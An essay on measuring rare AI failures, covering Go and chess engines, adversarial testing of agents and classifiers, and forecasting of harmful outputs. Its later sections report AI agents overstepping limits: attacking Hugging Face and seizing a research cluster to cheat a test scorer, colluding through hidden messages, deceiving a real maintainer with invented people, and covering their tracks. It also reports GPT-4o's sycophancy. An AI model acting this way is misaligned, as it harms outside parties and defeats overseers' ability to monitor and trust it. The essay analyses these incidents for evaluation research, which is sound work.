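The researchers report up to nine times more failures, which matches the first run for differences above 0.75. The second run found about 20 times as many as random search. Both ratios are uncertain because random search found failures in only 0.01% of 50,000 boards. That is about five boards, but any count from three to seven would round to the same percentage. The first run's roughly 45 large failures could therefore be 6 to 16 times the random count.

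The large failures are also unlikely to be 45 separate weaknesses. A single population can produce up to 20,000 boards, all descended from the same 1,000, so a run of 50,000 may contain only a few families. Many of the large failures may therefore come from closely related boards.

The genetic search found only about 60% as many differences above 0.05 as random search did. It may have kept testing variants of a few boards with large differences instead of sampling widely. Another possible reason is that it tested only the half-turn. If the random search took the largest difference over several transformations, as in the main experiment, it had more chances to exceed 0.05 on each board. A targeted search can find worse failures but fewer failures overall.

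Neither rate applies to real games, where the trigger rate for such boards is close to zero.

Fluri and colleagues found a wider gap in a much weaker system. They trained a small language model to predict whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. In 500 cases, they reworded one of the facts without changing its meaning. When they picked the fact at random, the model changed its verdict only in some cases where its prediction was already close to 50%. When they picked the fact to which the model gave the most weight, it changed its verdict in half of the cases where it had predicted no violation. It changed from violation to no violation in only 7% of cases. Unlike the chess search, the targeted test used information from inside the model.

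### The effect of deeper search

More visits made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Increasing visits eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, reduced the share of recommended moves with a difference above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5%, a factor of three. The share with a difference above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%, a factor of between six and seven. On a log-log plot, the failure rate fell almost in a straight line as visits increased. If that trend continued, reducing failures tenfold would take between 13 and 80 times as many visits, depending on the size of the failure.

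The largest contradictions disappeared sooner. At 1,600 visits, the recommended-move check found no difference above 0.75 in the positions from human games. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 400,000 positions would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 133,000. At the same number of visits, the genetic search found dozens of differences above 0.75 on boards without pawns. The two results come from different checks and different kinds of position, so their failure rates can't be compared directly. But they show that an engine can pass a very large test on ordinary positions and still fail badly on positions that almost never occur in ordinary games.

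The researchers also tested Stockfish, a chess engine with a different kind of search, after giving it enough computing to match Leela's strength. The version with a neural network examined about 81,000 positions per decision, and its recommended moves changed the rating by more than 0.5 in 1.1% of cases. The version with an older, hand-written evaluation needed about 4.1 million positions, and its rate was only 0.2%. When the researchers cut it to 81,000 as well, its rate rose to 1.2%. The larger search, not the older evaluation, therefore seems to explain why it was more consistent. (These rates can't be compared directly with Leela's 0.03%, because Stockfish reports a practically certain win much sooner, which inflates the differences.)

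A later replication supports this reading. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how language models evaluate chess positions, reports that Méndez and colleagues found Stockfish inconsistent under symmetries and colour swaps. Other researchers reproduced this under the original conditions, which included a search only ten half-moves deep. With deeper searches, positions from real games and other versions of Stockfish, they found the engine much more consistent. They also reported that each position had a depth beyond which the differences disappeared.

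Many of these chess failures may therefore be ordinary inaccuracies that enough search would remove, unlike KataGo's misjudgement of rings. A consistency check alone doesn't show whether an error follows a pattern.

Fluri and colleagues did not retrain either chess engine on the failures they found. The closest they came to repairing a model was an experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, on questions about future events. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's answers were off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of 175 question pairs. This fell to 2.9% when the researchers instructed it to write out the opposite question and answer both together. However, the share of questions for which GPT-4 gave clearly different answers to differently worded versions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That increase is only about five of 104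 questions and may be chance, but there was no sign that reducing one kind of contradiction helped with the other.

### Rare crashes and falls

A tester who doesn't know where a reliable system fails has few failures to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with two kinds of agent trained by trial and error. One drove a car in a racing simulator and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over. Each trial, which they call an *episode*, began with a random track or a random standing pose.

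An agent fails often early in training, so the records of its training contain many failures. The researchers trained a second neural network on each agent's records to predict how likely the agent was to fail from a given starting condition. To test the finished agent, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Predicting the risk took little computation compared with running the agent.

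Uesato and colleagues' method works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Wang and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they first trained their adversary against KataGo's old networks. But their adversary created positions that ordinary players hardly ever produce, whereas Uesato and colleagues only chose among starting conditions that the ordinary random process had already produced.

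They tested five agents of each kind. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, with the range in brackets:

| Agent | Random testing | Targeted testing | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times |

The median standing agent fell in about 0.001% of random episodes and about 3% of targeted ones. By the rule of three, a random tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. The agent's entire training took fewer than 300,000. A tester who ran a tenth as many random episodes as the agent trained on would most likely see no falls.

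The time saving was smaller, because the second network also had to be trained. For the standing agent, random testing took about 77 hours per failure. Targeted testing took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which made it about 61 times faster. For the driving agent, it was 27 times faster.

Uesato and colleagues also repeated the starts that had caused failures during training, beginning with the most recent. For the standing agents, this usually took far fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure, but one of the five passed every repeated start and still failed on others. The driving agents had fewer than 20 such starts that could occur in the normal test, and passed them all. The test with AlphaGo's 100 delusional positions could likewise miss failures on other positions.

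A targeted search normally reveals that a failure exists but not how common it is. The researchers recovered the ordinary failure rate with *importance sampling*, which gives less weight to failures from starts that the test chose too often. If ordinary use produces a start x with probability p(x) and the test chooses it with probability q(x), the estimate from n episodes is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ c × p(x)/q(x)

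where c is 1 if the agent failed in that episode and 0 otherwise. A failure from a start that the test chose 100 times too often therefore counts as one hundredth of a failure. The researchers made q(x) proportional to p(x) times the square root of the predicted risk, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right. If they are wrong, the estimate is still right on average, as long as every start that can cause a failure has some chance of selection. But a small sample may then miss the neglected failures and put the rate too low.

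With this method, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the standing agents' failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. Random testing needed 510,000, or 34 times as many. For driving, this method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. These gains are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the failure rate requires covering every weakness, not just the first one found.

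No one could apply this correction to the KataGo adversary's wins, because it requires knowing how often ordinary games lead to each position.

Targeted tests also helped the researchers choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of an agent trained to stand, saved at different points in its training. After 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the researchers could not use random testing to choose between those 36. With targeted testing, they could pick a version that was over three times more reliable than random testing would have selected on average. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the latest version would not have been a good substitute.

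The agents stayed fixed throughout these experiments, which therefore did not test the effect of training on the failures that the search found. However, the driving agents had already trained on hand-designed tracks with sharper turns than the normal ones, which cut their failure rate about 20-fold. This shows that practice on difficult cases can reduce failures in ordinary episodes, at least when the difficult cases closely resemble the ordinary ones. The targeted search still found a crash within about five episodes.

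### A text filter before and after training on attacks

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, retrained their system on attacks and tested it on both random and targeted inputs. They deliberately chose a simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed the next one, and a *classifier*, a second model that sorts texts into categories, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Accepting such a continuation counted as a failure.

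The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, most of them without injuries. They then attacked it in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data:

1. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier rated as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, reworded such stories, and the researchers kept 12,514 versions that still got past the classifier.
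3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

To measure failures in ordinary use, the researchers collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. They set the classifier to reject anything it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. At this setting it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets, but human raters found the accepted continuations almost as good as unfiltered ones.

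The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, and a version between them missed 3. Two misses is a rate of 0.08%, but with so few failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The test therefore could not show whether the extra training had made the classifier several times better, several times worse or neither. An 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate would have required about 57,000 injurious snippets for each classifier, or over two million random ones.

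Training on attacks roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure in the classifier, although the random test showed no change. With the rewriting tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44.

The gain from targeted search is harder to express as a single ratio here. Two misses in about 100,000 snippets means that a random tester would have to check about 50,000 to find one. At ten seconds each, that would take about 139 hours, more than 600 times as long as a tool-assisted attack on the original classifier. But the two methods may not count quite the same event, because contractors in the training rounds could submit an example once its score fell below 5%, whereas the random test used a much stricter limit of about 0.2%. Contractors could also write sentences that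 the language model would almost never have proposed, so their success is weak evidence of how often readers would have seen an injury.

Each new classifier resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier ones. But the attacks on the final classifier worked almost as well on its predecessors, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. Tseng and colleagues later found the same with KataGo, where the adversary that built larger rings also beat a network from before the February 2024 repair.

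The remaining failures also seemed less serious. One of the researchers rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had gotten past, and gave lower scores to the attacks on the more heavily trained versions. In the worst example against the original classifier, a character points out that another has only one hand left. In the worst example against the final classifier, a woman arrives in the afterlife and sees her father there, which only implies that he had died.

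But these ratings depended on the attacker. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better classifiers. When the researchers used the same rewriting tool with different tactics, they got the classifier to accept stories with direct and obvious injuries. The 26 minutes therefore measure how long the contractors needed to find a failure of any kind, and a more skilled attacker could still find worse ones.

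## Language models and agents in tests and in deployment

A Go engine is built only to win at Go, so its errors are all misjudgements. A general language model can also fail by doing something its developer does not want, even when it has understood the situation. This can be harder to notice than a lost game, because a user may like the faulty answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

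OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before launching the update. Standard test sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Results on the standard tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

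OpenAI's own experts had also spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results from the trial and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

Users then complained that the model was excessively flattering. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a more serious case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. That user was deliberately testing the model, but the flattery was so common that people could notice it without testing for it.

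The number of users helped too. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If only one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. But a larger trial before the launch would probably not have changed the decision to launch, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the answers. In the terms used earlier, t and f were high, but s was low because the trial counted many failures as successes.

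The training had a similar problem. OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Since users' ratings influenced both the training and the trial, the trial was a poor check on the training. Self-play ratings are a poor check on KataGo for the same reason when both players share a weakness.

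The GPT-4o failure was unwanted behaviour rather than a misjudgement like KataGo's. The model had learned to give answers that users rewarded, and OpenAI's tests found no general loss of ability. OpenAI applied the term "blind spot" to its own tests and metrics rather than to the model. It has since added sycophancy to its launch tests and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when trial results look good.

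### Forecasting rare outputs from a small sample

GPT-4o's flattery was common enough for experienced testers to sense that something was wrong, but a test may contain no examples of a much rarer failure. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such failures from queries that have not yet produced one.

The method relies on a language model choosing its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A normal test takes one answer per query and records a pass or a fail, so it can't distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose a particular harmful sentence and calculated how likely the model was to write it. This takes a single pass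 through the model and works even when the probability is tiny.

They then ranked the queries by this probability. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest probability is a rough estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth highest is a rough estimate of Q(100). The aim is to forecast Q(100,000), which 1,000 queries are too few to estimate directly.

To do so, they converted each probability p into a score

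ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls in nearly a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n and converting the score back to a probability gives

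−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). Because a is negative, k is positive, and Q(n) rises as the number of queries grows.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6) and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

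The same curve gives the share of queries above any threshold and the chance of at least one failure over the whole deployment. That chance can be high even when no single query is likely to cause one, because many small probabilities add up.

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used small samples of these requests to forecast the worst request in much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These misses probably involved very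 small probabilities, because the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was under two percentage points.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would make a developer more likely to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, did so 72% of the time.

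A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 complete answers to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing such an answer would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary instructions rather than requests for harm. They wrote 100,000 *system prompts*, the instructions a company gives a model before users talk to it, for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. The model then chose between two answers to each question, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest probability of the bad answer that any prompt would produce, and the forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the sample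 had pushed that probability above 50%. Developers would most need a forecast in those cases. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does in a real task.

The forecasts depend on future queries resembling the test queries, but Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt to the model's answers and that customers may start using the model in new ways. Their simulated attackers wrote requests meant to cause harm but did not adapt them, so the experiments fall between ordinary use and a targeted search. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

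The ten highest scores must also come from the kind of failure that will dominate later. In Go, for example, a sample of 1,000 ordinary games might contain no dangerous rings. The highest scores would then come from unrelated errors, and extrapolating from them would not help predict failures involving rings. The method is best suited to failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next. It could miss a rare, separate class of situations in which the system nearly always fails.

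The harmful answers were unwanted behaviour, because the developers had trained the models to refuse such requests. They could also count as misjudgements if the model failed to recognise what a request was for. But a model that refuses a query once and answers it the next time does not consistently misjudge it, whereas KataGo's network gives a position with a ring of stones the same bad evaluation every time.

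### Replaying real conversations before release

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of artificial queries. OpenAI has since compared forecasts with what its models did after release. In its method, Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI counts the failures in these replacements, then counts failures in real conversations after the release.

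The tests covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at any data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for types of misconduct whose frequency then rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from deliberately difficult prompts.

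Predicting how often a failure will occur is harder than predicting whether it will become more common. For the failure types that changed this much, the replays came closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, the replays would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The replays also beat the difficult prompts in all four comparisons, though that is a very small sample.

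A model may also recognise difficult prompts as a test and behave differently. In the replays, the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested about as often as in real use, and less often than in traditional tests. According to AlgeriaTech, the replays also revealed a new kind of misconduct in GPT-5.1 that traditional testing had missed.

Other developers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, so OpenAI repeated the experiment with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Five models wrote new answers, and one of them, GPT-5 Thinking, checked all the answers for 19 types of misconduct. People's use of chatbots has changed since many of the WildChat conversations took place, but the conversations were still informative about failure rates in real use.

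Replays make the test resemble ordinary use, but they can't measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). In a service with a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. Replaying conversations with the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would have produced plenty of flattery, but OpenAI would have needed a check for sycophancy, or an alert reader, to count it as a failure.

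### The attack on Hugging Face

Both forecasting methods start with what users ask, but the agents that caused trouble in 2026 reached harmful situations through their own actions. An *agent* here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*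 (2026). Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the following week, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

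Since "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents exchanged messages and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. These percentages are a poor guide to future risk, because the agents influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. So f was high among agents that had found the message board, and the overall rate was low mainly because few had found it. In addition, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

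METR found that the agents that joined the attack recognised it as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Others refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical". So this was mainly unwanted behaviour by systems that understood what they were doing.

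A mistaken belief contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, however. The agents had worked out how to derive the flags without using the intended flaws, but they thought the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. If the agents had known this, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would still have cheated.

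METR's account covers mainly 7 to 13 July and does not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they caught several errors in the agents' work.

The behaviour had begun well before July. According to OpenAI, an agent first messaged others on 12 May, during training. An internal team noticed such messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. KataGo's developer had likewise seen engines misjudge rings before anyone knew how badly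 an opponent could exploit this.

OpenAI discovered the activity only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. It already had software that checked models' written reasoning for misconduct, but had not run it on the tests. OpenAI says that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That version may have benefited from what OpenAI learned in the investigation, so the claim is weak evidence of what the software would have caught in July. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the model's pursuit of its developer's goals) as of security.

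### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered similar conduct in one of its own tests. It had given seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, 122 times in all. In 10 of these runs (8%), an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions and gives enough detail to separate the runs by model:

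| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also contacted real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

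The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the researchers' description of "a few connected behaviors". If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5's rate would be about 10% to 36%. Another set of 122 runs could easily give a figure very different from the 8% in this test. Axios also reports that OpenAI disclosed a further case the same day, which its outside testing partner Irregular had found.

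To measure what the models were capable of, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The public can't use the models in this form. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond its intended limits as the only way to solve the exercise. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

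It is less clear here than in the Hugging Face attack whether the agents knew what they were doing. AISI can't yet say when they understood that the people were real, or whether they thought everything was part of the exercise. An agent may have misjudged its situation by mistaking a real maintainer for a simulated one, or it may have engaged in unwanted conduct knowing the maintainer was real. After someone publicly challenged its code, the agent in the most serious case edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but it might have done the same in a simulation. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior".

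AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, about three days after the conduct began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found it through general network monitoring, since nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

### A system that searches on its own behalf

In the Go experiments, one program searched for weaknesses in another program, which then failed. In the two incidents of July 2026, the same agents did the searching and failed. Nobody was trying to make them misbehave, but they had difficult goals and kept looking for a way to reach them. They looked for weaknesses in the test and in other people's systems, rather than in themselves, and their failure was to use the ones they found.

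The trigger rate therefore depends on the task. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and METR cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. An agent that can finish its task properly has little reason to look for another way, so a trial with easy tasks could miss this conduct completely.

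The amount of computation also matters. In the chess experiments, deeper search removed most of the errors, but an agent that runs longer has more time to find something it should not use. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for an exceptionally long time were mainly responsible for the incident, and that some tried riskier strategies as they continued.

Communication between agents makes the risk harder to estimate from separate runs. Once one agent finds a way around a restriction and tells the others, the trigger rate rises for all of them. A thousand isolated runs without a failure would therefore be weak evidence about how a thousand agents that can exchange messages will behave. Replaying old conversations is also harder with agents, because each action changes what the agent sees next. OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents by simulating their tools' responses, but making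 those responses realistic remains a central problem.

Safeguards can change the rates as much as the task does. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. If the rate were 3% without these safeguards and 0.03% with them, a tester would need about 100 independent runs without them, or about 10,000 with them, for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. Switching the safeguards off thus makes rare conduct much easier to find, as a targeted search does, but the test then no longer measures how often the conduct would occur in ordinary use. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests and can't yet estimate how likely it is there.

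## Which kind of failure matters more for deployment and for oversight

The table compares the main cases. For most of them, nobody has measured the trigger rate, which is the share of uses in which the dangerous situation arises.

| Failure | How it came to light | Trigger rate | Who could recognise it | Did the repair last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's answer to Lee Sedol's wedge, 2016 | An opponent who adapted between games | Unknown (one clear case in five games) | Strong players, after analysis | Yes, for the positions DeepMind retested |
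| Ladders and the Flying Dagger opening | Ordinary play and analysis | Not counted | Beginners for ladders, strong players for the opening | Mostly, in KataGo |
| KataGo's early passing | Trained attacker | Not counted; harmless under human rules | Beginners | Yes, after a hand-written patch |
| Rings in KataGo | Developers saw the error, then a trained attacker won games with it | Under 0.1% of ordinary games (Wu's estimate) | Players with a few months' experience | No, up to the May 2024 network |
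| KataGo's gifts of two stones | Trained attacker | Common shape, rarely dangerous | Players who check the repetition rule | Yes, in 200 test games |
| Contradictory ratings in Leela Chess Zero | Random consistency checks | Unknown; large contradictions in 0.03% of master-game positions | Anyone who compares the two ratings | Nobody retrained it; deeper search helped |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Users, after launch | High, but not counted | Many users, though others liked it | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
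| Agents' attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | A security alert, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack | Unknown; at most 3.5% of agents joined | Security staff | Not established |
| Agents' actions in AISI's test, 2026 | General network monitoring | Unknown; unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Security staff | Not established |

A lost game of Go costs very little, while the attack on Hugging Face exposed private data. How much a failure matters therefore depends on the harm it does over all the uses of a system:

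expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average loss per failure

The failure rate here is t × f, where t is the trigger rate and f is the share of triggering situations in which the system fails. It excludes s, the share of failures that people notice, because unnoticed failures also do harm. But s still affects the total harm, since unnoticed failures continue for longer.

An adversary can make a rare failure much more frequent. Suppose KataGo loses one ordinary game in 10,000 because of rings, while an attacker wins 97.3% of the time. Attacks then cause as many losses as ordinary play once about one game in 9,700 is an attack. If the attacker picks games in which a loss does 100 times the usual harm, one attack in about a million games does as much harm as ordinary play. Which kind of failure matters more therefore depends heavily on how many attackers there are and what they can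 attack, and testing the engine can't measure either.

### The case for putting ordinary failures first

With enough use, even a rare failure is likely to occur without anyone trying to cause it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example from aviation, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. A popular chatbot answers far more questions than such a fleet flies hours, and its makers can't show that it is anywhere near as reliable.

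Copies of one model also share its errors. Human experts make different mistakes, so a second opinion often catches the first expert's error. If a million people consult copies of the same model, they may all get the same wrong answer, and comparing the copies will not expose the error.

Using a different system as a check helps, but less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each of two systems fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each system then fails once in 1,000 uses. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million uses, but they fail together once in 10,000.

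Go engines from several different groups all misjudge rings of stones, so they are not independent checks on one another. An older version of the same engine is not an independent check either. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on KataGo's strongest network also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, though not against a much earlier one.

Ordinary failures do tend to get noticed and fixed, as is often argued, but progress slows once the worst faults are gone. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a fault which causes frequent failures is usually found early, so developers remove the worst faults first. In their data from one command and control system, the expected time to the next failure after 40 repairs was 289 units, and testing up to that point had taken 22 times that long. After 130 repairs, the expected time had risen to 1,054 units,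 but testing had taken about 70 times that long. They also cite a study of some large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Widespread use partly makes up for this. A million copies running at once would accumulate 5,000 years of use in less than two days, so even a very rare fault would soon appear somewhere. Users found KataGo's ladder errors and its mistakes in the Flying Dagger opening in much the same way.

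However, the reply fails if no overseer can recognise the error. GPT-4o's flattery passed its trial because people liked the answers. People noticed it after launch because a layperson can recognise flattery. A subtly wrong answer about medicine or law might please the same people and never lead to a complaint, however many of them received it.

KataGo's early passing went unnoticed for years for a less worrying reason, as it did no harm in games played under human rules. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggests that players might have discovered it much earlier if it had let them win those games. A lack of complaints is reassuring when any serious failure would be obvious to the people affected, as a lost game is, but it is weak evidence when they depend on the system to know whether an answer is right.

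Fixing an error can also create another one. OpenAI, for example, had intended the GPT-4o update as an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system, and that the only way they know to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time afterwards.

### The case for putting failures found by search first

An attacker raises the loss per failure as well as the failure rate, because the attacker chooses when failures occur. Ordinary failures are spread over trivial and important uses, but an attacker can wait for a large payment or strike many copies of a system on the same day.

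Good average performance gives no warning of such a failure, and the system's own confidence may not either. In the games KataGo lost to the ring attack, it predicted the result less accurately than usual until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's predictions changed more slowly and were less confident. They might have given better warning, but only someone who had already found the attack would have had them.

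Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind separately found a weakness like KataGo's in a private copy of AlphaZero by training an attacker against it. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

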